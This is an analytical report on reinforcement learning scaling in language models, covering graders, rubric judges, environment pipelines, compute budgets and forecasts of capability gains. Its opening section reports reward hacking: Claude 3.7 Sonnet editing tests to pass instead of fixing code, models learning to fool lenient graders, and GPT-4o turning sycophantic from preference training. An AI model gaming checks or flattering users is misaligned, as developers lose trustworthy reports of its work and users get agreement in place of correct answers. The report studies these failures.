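A model reward hacks when it gets a high score through a loophole without doing the intended task. Patel and AJ give an early example in which researchers trained a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm learned to flip the block upside down instead of stacking it.

Language models have found loopholes too. An outside evaluator found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited tests to make them pass instead of correcting the code. Anthropic had identified the problem before release but only partly fixed it. It greatly reduced reward hacking in Claude 4 by improving the environments, making reward signals clearer and monitoring the model. Barber and Denain's interviewees still said that the most important quality of a task is that it resists reward hacking, even though models had become less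 prone to reward hacking over the previous year.

A weak grader does more harm as RL compute grows, because the model has more chances to exploit it. If one rollout in 10,000 cheats successfully, a run of 1,000 rollouts has about a 90% chance of containing no successful cheating, while a run of a million will contain about 100 cases. Training reinforces each of these as strongly as it would a correct solution. A trick such as editing the tests also works on many tasks, so training may reinforce it more often than any one correct solution. If the lab notices only at the end, it may have to throw away the whole run.

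Hard tasks need especially strict graders. Suppose a grader wrongly accepts 1% of failed attempts. If the model solves a task half the time, only about 1% of the attempts that pass are false successes. At a true success rate of 2%, which some interviewees consider high enough for training, a third of them are false. At 0.1%, 91% are false, and the model mostly learns to fool the grader. As labs move to harder tasks, they have to improve their graders to keep the share of false successes from rising.

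Even well-known tests can be unreliable. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified after finding real faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it checked, according to 虎嗅网. Labs had used this benchmark for years to measure progress in software engineering. Faults in newer, less closely examined training tasks would therefore not be surprising.

### Scoring work that has no automatic check

Much office work has no equivalent of a software test. For such work, labs can have another model grade the output against a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points for each. A rubric for medical advice might give points for telling a patient with chest pain to seek urgent care and take points away for a wrong dose. OpenAI had more than 260 physicians write rubrics for HealthBench, its test of how well models answer medical questions.

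Patel and AJ give several examples of labs using judges in RL. OpenAI used a judge to train models to follow its safety rules, with only synthetic data. The models became safer and refused fewer harmless requests, and the improvement carried over to situations unlike those in training. For Deep Research, its tool for writing researched reports, OpenAI used both questions with known answers and tasks that a judge scored against a rubric. Alibaba trained Qwen3 in more than 20 domains with three kinds of scoring: fixed rules, a judge with a reference answer, and a judge without one.

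These examples show that rubric and judge rewards can be part of successful training, but not how much the rewards contributed. In GDPval, an OpenAI test of work from 44 occupations, experts compare a model's work with a professional's. By January 2026, they judged GPT-5.2's work to be as good or better about 71% of the time. Models had clearly become good at work that programs can't easily check, but they had also had a great deal of other training, so this result doesn't show how much the rewards contributed either.

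Softer rewards can also go wrong in ways that are hard to notice. GPT-4o became sycophantic partly because OpenAI had trained it on users' preferences, and people often like being agreed with. A judge may likewise score a confident, well-presented report above a correct one. A rubric rewards only what its author thought to include. Similarly, one neolab researcher said that many coding solutions may pass the tests while only some are well designed.

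Better models can reduce these problems when used as judges, because stronger reasoning helps them apply a rubric more accurately. RL would then help produce the graders for more RL. But the model in training also gets better at finding weaknesses in the judge, so a lab can't count on automatic improvement. Rubric rewards probably let labs use RL on many more kinds of work, but with a less reliable gain per unit of compute than exact checks give.

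### Using AI to build environments

Labs can produce coding tasks in large numbers because public software projects already include tests. Kourabi and Patel describe an automated pipeline, SWE-rebench, that starts with about 450,000 proposed code changes from 30,000 projects. It keeps changes that the developers accepted, address a clearly described problem, and add or alter tests. A language model then reads each project's files and writes instructions for installing it. Finally, the pipeline runs the tests before and after the human fix, and keeps a task only if at least one test fails beforehand, all the failing tests pass afterwards, and nothing else breaks. About 21,000 tasks remain, less than 5% of the proposed changes.

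Another pipeline, SWE-smith, gets more tasks from each project by adding new bugs. It may have a language model insert a subtle error into working code, or it may swap the branches of an if/else statement. It then checks that each bug makes at least one existing test fail. A lab could use both methods on the same project, and Kourabi and Patel think that frontier labs probably do something like this. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train V3.2. Private code would supply more tasks, and Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers are acquiring failed start-ups just to make environments from their code.

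This kind of automation works less well where no tests exist. One lab researcher told Barber and Denain that people commonly use AI to write copies of websites that are so full of bugs they are useless for training. Some companies have models write rubrics, but as of January 2026 people still wrote most of them, and labs preferred human-made data. AI seems to save the most labour in setting up software and producing variations of a task. People still need to decide what counts as good work and check that the grader measures it.

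That may change fairly soon. In *Trust me bro just one more RL scale up*, from 2025, Greenblatt guessed that human engineers need a few days to make a good new class of environments. To do this mostly on its own, an AI would have to complete day-long tasks at least 80% of the time, which Greenblatt expected in about three years. METR found that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, so three years now looks too long. Greenblatt also expected the change to be gradual, because AI can reduce the human work per task long before it can do the whole job.

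### Patel's objection

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel sees the demand for environments as a sign that models generalise poorly. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he points out that people don't have to rehearse every program they might use at work. He argues that if models will soon learn on the job as people do, labs have little reason to teach them Excel or web browsing in advance, and that otherwise AI capable of most human work is not close.

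Patel illustrates this with a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel answered that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that a job contains hundreds of such small tasks, which change from day to day. Building a separate training process for each would not be worthwhile. If Patel is right, AI labs would need new environments for every skill, and the shortage of tasks would persist however many chips they had.

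One reply is that labs only need RL to produce an automated AI researcher, which could then work out how to make models learn from experience. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that has occupied people for decades. He adds that a lab with this plan would have no need to teach its models to make PowerPoint slides. This second point is weak because labs also need revenue, and businesses will pay for good slides.

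Another reply is that teaching a skill once during training is more efficient than having every copy of the model learn it separately for each customer. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but thinks most jobs depend heavily on knowledge specific to one company.

Surge AI's transfer experiments also weaken the objection, because small sets of tasks improved models on work outside those sets. Labs may therefore not need separate tasks for every skill, though other experiments found large gaps in transfer. The labs' purchases are also inconclusive, because a lab might buy spreadsheet tasks either because its model can't generalise to spreadsheets or because the model already succeeds 80% of the time and customers want 99%.

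### Whether tasks or chips are the limit

Labs spend far more on compute than on tasks. By You's estimate, Anthropic's compute spending was close to $40 billion a year as of the third quarter of 2026, so $1 billion a year for environments would be about 2.5% as much. Forlini (2026) writes in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic's success depends on access to compute. If more good tasks were available at current prices, a leading lab could easily afford them.

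However, money can't increase the supply of good tasks very quickly. Barber and Denain's interviewees described maintaining quality while scaling up as the main bottleneck. Experts are fairly easy to find, but someone has to manage them, check their work and make sure they don't have a language model write the tasks. One seller said this difficulty kept the company's revenue from growing faster. Sellers have an interest in saying so, but researchers at neolabs, who are on the buying side, described the same problem.

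A rough estimate is that an RL run of 2.5e25 FLOP might need about 290,000 tasks. This assumes that the run costs about $280 million, at the utilisation and chip prices given earlier, and that each use of a task takes $480 of compute. It also assumes two uses per task, since Mechanize says that a lab typically uses a task only a couple of times in a run. The tasks would cost $58 million to $580 million at the usual prices. If the lab could use each task 25 times, as in Tan and colleagues' experiments with small models, it would need only 23,000, about as many as one automated coding pipeline produces. Shorter rollouts or cheaper compute would raise both task counts.

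For mathematics and well-tested code, chips are therefore probably a tighter limit than tasks, since labs can generate tasks automatically and check the results exactly. For long, realistic work in other fields, the supply of tasks with reliable graders is more likely to be the tighter limit. Labs can increase that supply with more staff, better judges and AI-built environments, but this takes months, and Greenblatt doubts that better environments will push progress above its existing trend. A lab that suddenly got ten times as many chips could run ten times as much RL straight away, but it would need longer to find enough useful tasks for it.

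## What released models show about the gains from reinforcement learning

Released models are the only direct evidence of what RL has achieved at frontier scale, using the tasks and chips that labs actually had. They are hard to interpret because labs usually change several things at once. In December 2026, Kaplan held pretraining quality nearly constant by comparing models that had reached the same pretraining loss.

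### Models with equal pretraining loss

To calculate pretraining loss, a lab tests the model on text it has not trained on and averages the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). At a loss of 0.904, the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 40% (e^−0.904 ≈ 0.40), compared with about 47% at a loss of 0.761. The loss describes the model before RL, so it does not include what RL adds.

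Kaplan measured capability with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI sets the ECI scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them. The table lists Kaplan's figures, as 机器之心 reports them, beside Epoch AI's public scores.

| Model | Release | Pretraining loss | AECI | Public ECI (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
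| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 (117.9–130.6) |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 (139.9–143.8) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 (143.9–148.9) |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 (131.4–139.3) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 | 130 (fixed) |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.1 (129.0–139.1) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.6 (138.1–143.5) |

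"Claude 3.6" is the informal name for an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two labs measure loss on different text, so losses can be compared only within the same lab.

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's index, although its loss was only 0.002 lower. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than either and scored only 137. Loss therefore gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound", in Kaplan's words, which Faisal (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. The public scores tell much the same story, so the result doesn't depend on Anthropic's choice of benchmarks. Even the top of GPT-4o's interval is 13 points below the bottom of o3's. The step from Claude 3.5 to 3.6 Sonnet is less certain, because the interval for 3.6 includes 130.

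### What else changed between the models

Comparing models with equal loss does not isolate the effect of RL. Unlike GPT-4o, o1 and o3 reason at length before they answer. Epoch AI ran o1 and o3 at their high reasoning setting and gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet up to 64,000 tokens for thinking. The labs also changed the rest of post-training, including the worked examples that models imitate before RL.

Equal loss also doesn't guarantee equal pretraining. OpenAI measured loss on code from its own codebase, so a base model could have improved at science or mathematics without any change in that loss. If a lab measures loss before mid-training, any gain from mid-training will look like a gain from RL.

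A few other pairs of models help separate these effects. OpenAI released GPT-4.1, which answers without long reasoning, two days before o3. It scored 137.4 on the public index, about 9 points above GPT-4o and 9 points below o3. So roughly half of o3's lead over GPT-4o may come from improvements that OpenAI could also give to a model without long reasoning. This is only a rough split. GPT-4.1 may have had better pretraining than GPT-4o, and may also have learned from the output of reasoning models, in which case some of its gain came indirectly from RL.

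DeepSeek's models show a smaller gap. DeepSeek-R1 scored 139.3 in January 2025, and an updated DeepSeek-V3, which does not use long reasoning, scored 136.5 two months later, though the intervals for the two scores overlap. An updated R1 scored 141.7 in May.

The step from o1 to o3 is the best available measure of the gains from more RL, because both models reason at length and have nearly the same loss. o3 used ten times as much RL compute as o1 and scored 6.5 points higher on Anthropic's index and 4.5 points higher on the public one. Some of that gain probably came from better tasks and methods, or from longer answers, so the extra compute alone may have contributed less. The gain from GPT-4o to o1 was more than twice as large, but that step introduced both substantial RL and long reasoning, which a lab can do only once.

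### The pace of progress since 2024

If RL made a large difference, overall progress should have sped up when labs began to scale it. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the ECI rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, though it warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. Growth in METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, sped up by 40% in October 2024.

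The fitted bend falls in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. The fitting method may be part of the reason it falls so early. If a series jumps in September, a fitted line that can bend but not jump will tend to bend earlier. But the best score was also rising before any reasoning model came out, from 127.3 for GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 to 132.3 for Gemini 1.5 Pro in May, though the intervals for those two models overlap.

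Fitting a separate trend to each kind of model avoids this problem. Epoch AI calculates that since September 2024, the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year and the best other models 6. At the reasoning models' pace, the 4.5 to 6.5 points between o1 and o3 equal four to six months of progress. The two models came out four months apart, so a tenfold increase in RL compute kept OpenAI only on the reasoning models' trend or slightly above it.

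Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests this more carefully. It fits eight kinds of curve to early data, checks how well each predicts the next six months, then adds another data point and repeats the test. It does this for four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks.

On the first three measures, two straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. A single large gain from the first RL runs would explain the higher start, but the steeper slope means that something kept adding capability afterwards. Several other accelerating curves also predicted well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain.

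WeirdML showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, unlike in recent RL training. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could have gone undetected.

The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers and which labs have deliberately trained for. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. A speedup concentrated in these two fields fits the results of experiments on transfer. It is also evidence that RL contributed, since a general improvement in the models would have sped up progress on WeirdML too. But labs increased RL, inference compute and written reasoning within the same few months, so we can't tell from the timing which mattered most.

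The size of an ECI point depends on assumptions in the statistical model that combines the benchmarks, much as with IQ, so 15 points a year is about twice as fast as 8 only on that scale. The ECI and the time horizon also both emphasize programming heavily, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent measurements would be.

### Two labs, two accelerations

OpenAI accounted for most of the industry's acceleration in 2024. In a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong thread, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began improving faster around the arrival of reasoning models, while Anthropic's did not do so until late 2025. Each lab's pace of improvement roughly doubled once.

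The public scores broadly support this, as the following calculation from the start and end points of each period shows.

| Models compared | Period | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o | March 2022 – May 2024 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 | May 2024 – December 2025 | 15 |
| Claude 2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | July 2023 – June 2024 | 11.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 | June 2024 – November 2025 | 14 |

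OpenAI's pace more than tripled between these periods, while Anthropic's rose by only a fifth. Anthropic then sped up further. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, which implies that Anthropic gained about 19 points a year from Opus 4.5 to August 2026.

METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to the use of AI in research. nostalgebraist asks whether large-scale RL could explain it instead, with the effect reaching Anthropic a year later than OpenAI. This alternative is worth considering because nobody credits AI coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration in 2024, when the agents were too weak to help much. Under this explanation, each lab gets one lasting increase in its pace of progress from scaling up RL, and Anthropic has now had that increase too.

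The losses of Anthropic's models fell from 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, so Anthropic's pretraining was improving over the same period. METR had internal data that outsiders have not seen. Late RL may explain part of the acceleration, but the public scores are not enough to separate its effect from that of better pretraining or faster research.

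### Ord's estimate from OpenAI's charts

Reasoning models get better partly because they write more before answering, and the user or the lab pays for that on every question. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord tried to separate this effect from the effect of training, and estimated that RL compute must grow 10,000-fold to match a 100-fold increase in inference compute. He used charts OpenAI published when it launched o1, which show the model's accuracy on AIME against RL compute and against inference compute, both on logarithmic scales.

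The estimate depends on the ratio of two slopes. If accuracy rises by a points for each tenfold increase in RL compute and by b points for each tenfold increase in inference compute, then a 100-fold increase in inference compute adds 2b points, and it takes 2b/a tenfold increases in RL compute to match that gain. This equals four tenfold increases, or 10,000-fold, only if a is half of b. For instance, if a tenfold increase in inference compute added 30 points, a tenfold increase in RL compute would add 15.

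Multiplying RL compute by k then brings the same gain as multiplying inference compute by the square root of k. The tenfold increase in RL compute from o1 to o3 would bring about the same gain as giving o1 3.2 times as much inference compute. A lab that increased RL compute fivefold, from 0.2 times its pretraining compute to an equal amount, would get the same gain as from 2.2 times as much inference compute.

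The 10,000 figure is less certain than it looks because the slope ratio is an exponent in the calculation, so a small error in reading a chart changes the result a lot.

| Slope for RL divided by slope for inference (a/b) | RL increase that matches 100 times the inference compute |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 0.67 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 10,000 |
| 0.4 | 100,000 |

AIME is also a single contest with short numerical answers. Longer thinking helps greatly with such problems because a model can try several approaches and check each one. It helps less when a model lacks a fact or has to learn how an unfamiliar program behaves. On such tasks, the slope for inference might be much flatter, which would make the comparison more favorable to RL, but the slope for RL might be flat too.

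Scores are also bounded between 0% and 100%, which distorts slopes measured in percentage points. Going from 35% to 65% multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 3.4, while going from 65% to 95%, also a 30-point gain, multiplies them by 10. If the RL line ran from 65% to 95% and the inference line from 35% to 65%, an apparent slope ratio of 0.5 would become 0.94 when measured in log odds. RL compute would then have to rise about 130-fold, rather than 10,000-fold, to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference compute. If both lines cover the same range, the correction mostly disappears.

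The most important objection is that OpenAI drew the inference chart for a model that had already been through RL, so the slope b is partly a product of RL. GPT-4o had practically the same pretraining loss as o1, but it had not learned to use thousands of tokens to correct its own mistakes, and 100 times as many tokens would probably have helped it much less. Counting the whole benefit of long reasoning as an inference gain therefore understates the contribution of RL, while counting it all as an RL gain ignores the extra compute that longer answers require.

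Ord's conclusion about costs still holds despite this objection. He argues that labs could afford such large increases in RL compute only because they started from a very low base, and that most future gains from this kind of training will require models to write ever more tokens. If an RL run costs $1 million and each of the model's answers costs one cent, matching the gain from 100 times as much thinking through RL would take a $10 billion run, while the longer answers would cost an extra 99 cents each. The bigger run would pay for itself after about 10 billion answers, which is feasible for a popular product. If the first run had cost $100 million, the bigger one would cost $1 trillion, which no lab could afford.

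### Whether recent gains depend on longer answers

If most of the gains come from longer answers, progress could slow when users refuse to pay for more. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that most recent progress probably doesn't depend on increases in inference spending that can't be sustained. A commenter on the post suggested checking whether the cost of inference doubles faster than the length of the tasks that models can complete, and another replied with a link to a more detailed analysis of inference costs on METR's tasks.

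Comparing the two doubling times matters because longer tasks also take people longer. If models go from one-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks and the inference cost per task also rises eightfold, the inference cost per hour of human work is unchanged, so the higher cost per task is no reason for progress to stop. If the cost per task rose 64-fold, the model would become eight times as expensive relative to a person, and the trend could not last.

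This test and Ord's estimate measure different things, so both could be right. Ord estimates what it takes to score higher on a fixed task, whereas in this test the task grows. Raising a model's score on the same contest might take 100 times as much thinking, even while cheaper chips and better models keep the price of an hour's work roughly constant.

A model's gains from longer reasoning might also extend well beyond the lengths used in its training. If a model trained on rollouts of 100,000 tokens still benefited from thinking for a million, the lab wouldn't need to train it on million-token rollouts, which take ten times as much compute to generate. Each million-token answer would still take ten times as much compute, so the saving would apply only to training. Models seem to differ in this ability. In a research note of 5 December 2026, three METR researchers suggested that some models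 make better use of additional output tokens than others, and that progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores even when pretraining loss hardly changes, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

### The pretraining acceleration of 2026

Most of the gain in OpenAI's models up to late 2025 almost certainly came after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. GPT-5.2 still scores 26 points higher than GPT-4 on the public index.

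The one weakness in the comparison with GPT-4 is that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, and a chart that doesn't correct for this would understate some of the progress in pretraining. The change doesn't affect comparisons between models that share the new tokenizer, such as GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, which are still 24 points apart.

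The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models began to fall faster in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR article by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), fits a bent line to the trend. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a factor of between four and ten. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761 in November, and an unreleased OpenAI model reached 0.732.

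Some of the recent progress that people credit to RL may therefore come from pretraining. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that the change was sudden because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years before it finished a new pretrained model, known as Spud, in the spring of 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as the result of two years of research. On this account, OpenAI could then apply its accumulated improvements and use chips it had not been able to use well before, in several larger runs one after another. If this is right, the overhang that OpenAI used up in 2026 was in pretraining.

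The measurements also have problems. OpenAI acknowledges that it used a small amount of test text, and Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Kaplan points out that a lab can change the measured loss without making the final model better or worse, for example by adjusting how quickly the updates shrink at the end of pretraining.

Anthropic's curve shows a milder version of the same change. The loss fell by 0.063, or 0.02 a year, between Claude 1 in March 2023 and Mythos Preview in April 2026. It fell by another 0.025, or 0.043 a year, in the seven months to an internal model of November 2026. That is about twice as fast, but comparing a released model with an internal one overstates the speedup, because a lab has its internal models before it could release them. Among released models, the loss fell only about half as far, from 0.250 for Mythos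 Preview to 0.237 for Fable 5.2. Techkoll reports that METR also finds the acceleration less clear at Anthropic than at OpenAI, partly because Anthropic's loss had not been as flat before.

### The missing jump in capability

Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index, the MCI, shows a break in early 2026, though a sevenfold acceleration in pretraining should have produced one. The straight line for reasoning models started at 136.6 with o1-mini in September 2024, and at 14 points a year it would reach 164.6 in September 2026. According to Lee, the highest score that month was GPT-6 Astra's 166, which is close to the line.

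GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 below GPT-4o's, and it scored 10 points higher on Anthropic's index. At that rate, the drop in loss from o3 (0.902) to GPT-6.2 Astra (0.761) should have added about 50 points. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4, only 27 points above o3, and that gain includes whatever OpenAI got from 19 more months of RL. The 50-point estimate is too high, because part of GPT-4.5's lead over GPT-4o must have come from better post-training. But the discrepancy is big enough to rule out the idea that a given drop in loss always produces the same gain in capability.

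The METR researchers' hypothesis about output tokens would explain some of this. Neither index limits how much a model can write, so a model can score well through good pretraining or through good use of long reasoning. If OpenAI's models improved mainly in their use of tokens in 2024 and 2025, and mainly in pretraining in 2026, the combined score could rise steadily while the loss curve bends sharply. The researchers present this as a possibility, in a type of note that METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

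In that case, RL and long reasoning would have contributed less per year in 2026 than in 2025, and pretraining would have made up the difference, keeping the total steady. OpenAI's scores are consistent with this. On the public index, OpenAI gained about 20 points a year from GPT-4o to o3, then only 8 a year from o3 to GPT-5.2, while its loss stayed nearly flat across both periods. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra, with pretraining improving again, it gained about 18 a year. The slow period did not show in the industry's trend because other labs led during it. For example, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, and GPT-5.2 scored 152 a month later.

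That is the clearest sign in released models that RL on an unchanged base brings diminishing gains, but it depends on two models. GPT-5.2's interval runs from 149 to 157, so the slow pace could have been anywhere from 3 to 16 points a year. OpenAI also hasn't disclosed how much RL compute it added after o3, and it may have chosen to make its models cheaper instead of stronger.

The indices could also be failing to capture a real jump. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that capabilities are getting harder to measure. The two versions of the ECI nearly agree on the models of 2024 and 2025, but Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 on the public version and 174.6 on Anthropic's. That is a gain since Claude 3.7 Sonnet of 15 points a year on the public index and 23 on Anthropic's. Some of the difference arises because Anthropic tests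 its own models in their best internal configuration. More of it probably comes from the choice of benchmarks, since a test that most models have nearly mastered can no longer separate the strongest ones. Whether capability appears to have sped up in 2026 therefore depends partly on the index used.

Anthropic's models also show that training after pretraining still mattered in 2026. Between Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 in August, the loss fell by only 0.002, but the score on Anthropic's index rose by 4.7 points. An internal model from August had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238 compared with 0.243) but scored 1.6 points lower. Kaplan's figures don't show how much of either difference came from RL compute and how much from better tasks, methods or data.

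## Forecasts made from the headroom and how they turned out

It isn't possible to tell from a finished model how much RL compute contributed to it, but earlier forecasts can be compared with what happened. RL used little compute in early 2025, and several people used this to forecast what labs would do next and what would result. Their forecasts of how fast labs would scale RL have mostly come true, at least in chip-hours. Their forecasts of how this would affect the pace of progress were less accurate, and some of the correct forecasts were based on wrong numbers.

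### Amodei's crossover point

Amodei made the first of these forecasts in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025. He called the moment a "crossover point" because RL spending was still small and gains were cheap, though companies were already working to raise that spending into the billions of dollars. Several companies could then make good reasoning models, but he predicted this would quickly change as everyone moved up the scaling curve.

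The premise was accurate. DeepSeek's two RL runs for R1 took about 142,000 chip-hours, or $284,000 at $2 an hour, and produced a model that scored close to o1. The gains that followed at other labs were clearest in mathematics and programming, the fields Amodei had named. The spending forecast has probably also come true. If RL took a fifth as much compute as the rest of GPT-6 Astra's training, it would have cost about $1.8 billion at 5% utilisation and $2 per H100-hour.

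The forecast about competition has been less accurate. Smaller companies such as Cursor and Moonshot AI were still releasing capable models trained with RL in 2026. Amodei's argument holds if each company has to pay for its own RL scaling, but a company can get much of the improvement from another company's model, as Nvidia did by training on R1's reasoning.

Amodei also wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. That forecast depended on millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars in total, so it is a poor test of the argument about RL.

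### The date of parity

In May 2025 Epoch AI used the same premise to forecast when RL scaling would slow. RL compute had grown tenfold in the four months from o1 to o3 and was probably within a factor of 1,000 of the compute used in the largest training runs. If it kept growing tenfold every few months, it would catch up with those runs in perhaps a year. After that it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning models might slow too.

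The timing is easy to calculate for a single lab. Let d be the number of months in which RL compute grows tenfold, and let pretraining compute grow fourfold a year. Then

months to parity = log10(1/r) / (1/d − log10(4)/12).

If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining (r = 0.01), it must grow 100-fold relative to pretraining to catch up. If RL compute grows tenfold every four months (d = 4) and pretraining compute grows tenfold every 20 months, the ratio between them shrinks tenfold every five months, so RL catches up in ten months.

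| RL ratio at the start | Months to parity, tenfold every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| 0.01 | 7.1 | 10 | 13.3 |
| 0.001 | 10.6 | 15 | 20 |

The date when RL compute catches up with the largest training runs depends on the logarithm of the ratio between them, so a tenfold error in the starting point moves the date by only five months when d = 4. This limited the effect of Epoch AI's estimate for R1, which was far too high. If o3 used 6e24 FLOP of RL, as that estimate implied, and the largest runs used 1e26 FLOP in April 2025, RL would have caught up by October 2025. If o3 used 1e23 FLOP, as DeepSeek's later figures suggest, RL would have caught up in July 2026.

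xAI announced parity for Grok 4 in July 2025, two months after the forecast, and Cursor passed it in February 2026. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in November 2025 that companies were already spending more compute on RL than on pretraining. But according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he based this on what people were saying on Twitter, so it is weak confirmation. In chip-hours, then, the forecast was right for at least some labs. In FLOP, the leading models may still be below parity.

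Epoch AI was also right that growth would slow. At the pace from o1 to o3, RL compute would have multiplied 18,000-fold in the 17 months from o3 to GPT-6 Astra. If o3's RL took 6e24 FLOP, that would have brought RL compute to more than 100 times Astra's entire training compute. Even if o3's RL took only 1e23, the result would have been about twice Astra's entire training compute. It is less clear how sharply growth slowed. If Astra's RL took between 1.6e26 and 4.7e26 FLOP, RL compute still grew tenfold about every five months from the lower o3 figure, or every 9 to 12 months from the higher one.

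Capability gains slowed only partly as predicted. OpenAI's scores rose more slowly between o3 and GPT-5.2, but other labs kept the industry on trend, and OpenAI recovered when its pretraining improved. Epoch AI had allowed for this outcome by noting that data and algorithms, rather than compute, might have driven most of the progress in reasoning models.

### Room for thirty times more

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, reached a similar view that month from different numbers. Greenblatt guessed that o3's RL had taken about as much chip time as GPT-4's pretraining, and that AI companies had enough chips for about 30 times more. If RL compute kept growing at the pace from o1 to o3, they would use up that headroom in six months. Greenblatt thought a shortage of useful environments was holding RL back, but expected companies to fix this fairly soon. Greenblatt also thought performance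 on tasks such as agentic software engineering would probably keep rising log-linearly for at least another two or three factors of ten in RL compute.

On this guess, o3's RL had already used about as many chip-hours as its pretraining, since Greenblatt believed that few released models had used much more pretraining compute than GPT-4. Companies had room to scale RL further because they used only part of their chips for any one model, but another 30-fold increase from r = 1 would have multiplied total training compute by 15.5. Epoch AI and Greenblatt therefore agreed that rapid scaling would end soon, but they disagreed about how much RL compute o3 had used, and OpenAI has never resolved that disagreement.

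Greenblatt also listed open questions, some of which now have answers. One was whether the returns from pretraining were mostly gone or only looked disappointing because companies had not yet scaled it enough. The fast improvement in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 shows that the returns were not gone. Another was whether progress would slow substantially once RL caught up with the available compute, and across the industry it did not.

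A third question was where o3's environments had come from. If people had built most of them by hand, the labour required would slow the scaling of RL, but generating them with programs or AI would make scaling easier. Labs turned out to use both methods, generating coding tasks automatically but still depending on people for most other work.

### A GPT-3 moment for reinforcement learning

In June 2025 the founders of Mechanize made a more ambitious forecast in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They predicted that labs would soon use RL to train models on thousands of varied environments instead of a few, and that these models would adapt quickly to entirely new tasks. They expected RL to repeat what had happened with GPT-3 in 2020, when OpenAI showed that a model trained on enough varied text could do many tasks after seeing a few examples, without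 separate training for each.

They measured the training tasks this would need by how long people would take to do them. By their figures, R1 trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems at five minutes each, or six years of continuous work, and used 6e23 FLOP. Raising RL to 6e26 FLOP, roughly the budget of a frontier pretraining run, would then require about 6,000 years of tasks. They rounded this to 10,000 years, about the total effort that went into a product like Windows Server 2008 or the game GTA V.

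Both inputs to the original estimate now look wrong. R1-Zero trained on about 208,000 questions, or two years of work, and used about 1e22 FLOP. Those figures would put the requirement at 120,000 years. But labs now train larger models and can run more rollouts on each task. With 100 billion active parameters instead of 37 billion, and 100 rollouts per task instead of 26, the requirement falls to about 11,000 years. The original estimate may therefore be close to correct, but only because later changes in training happen to offset its errors.

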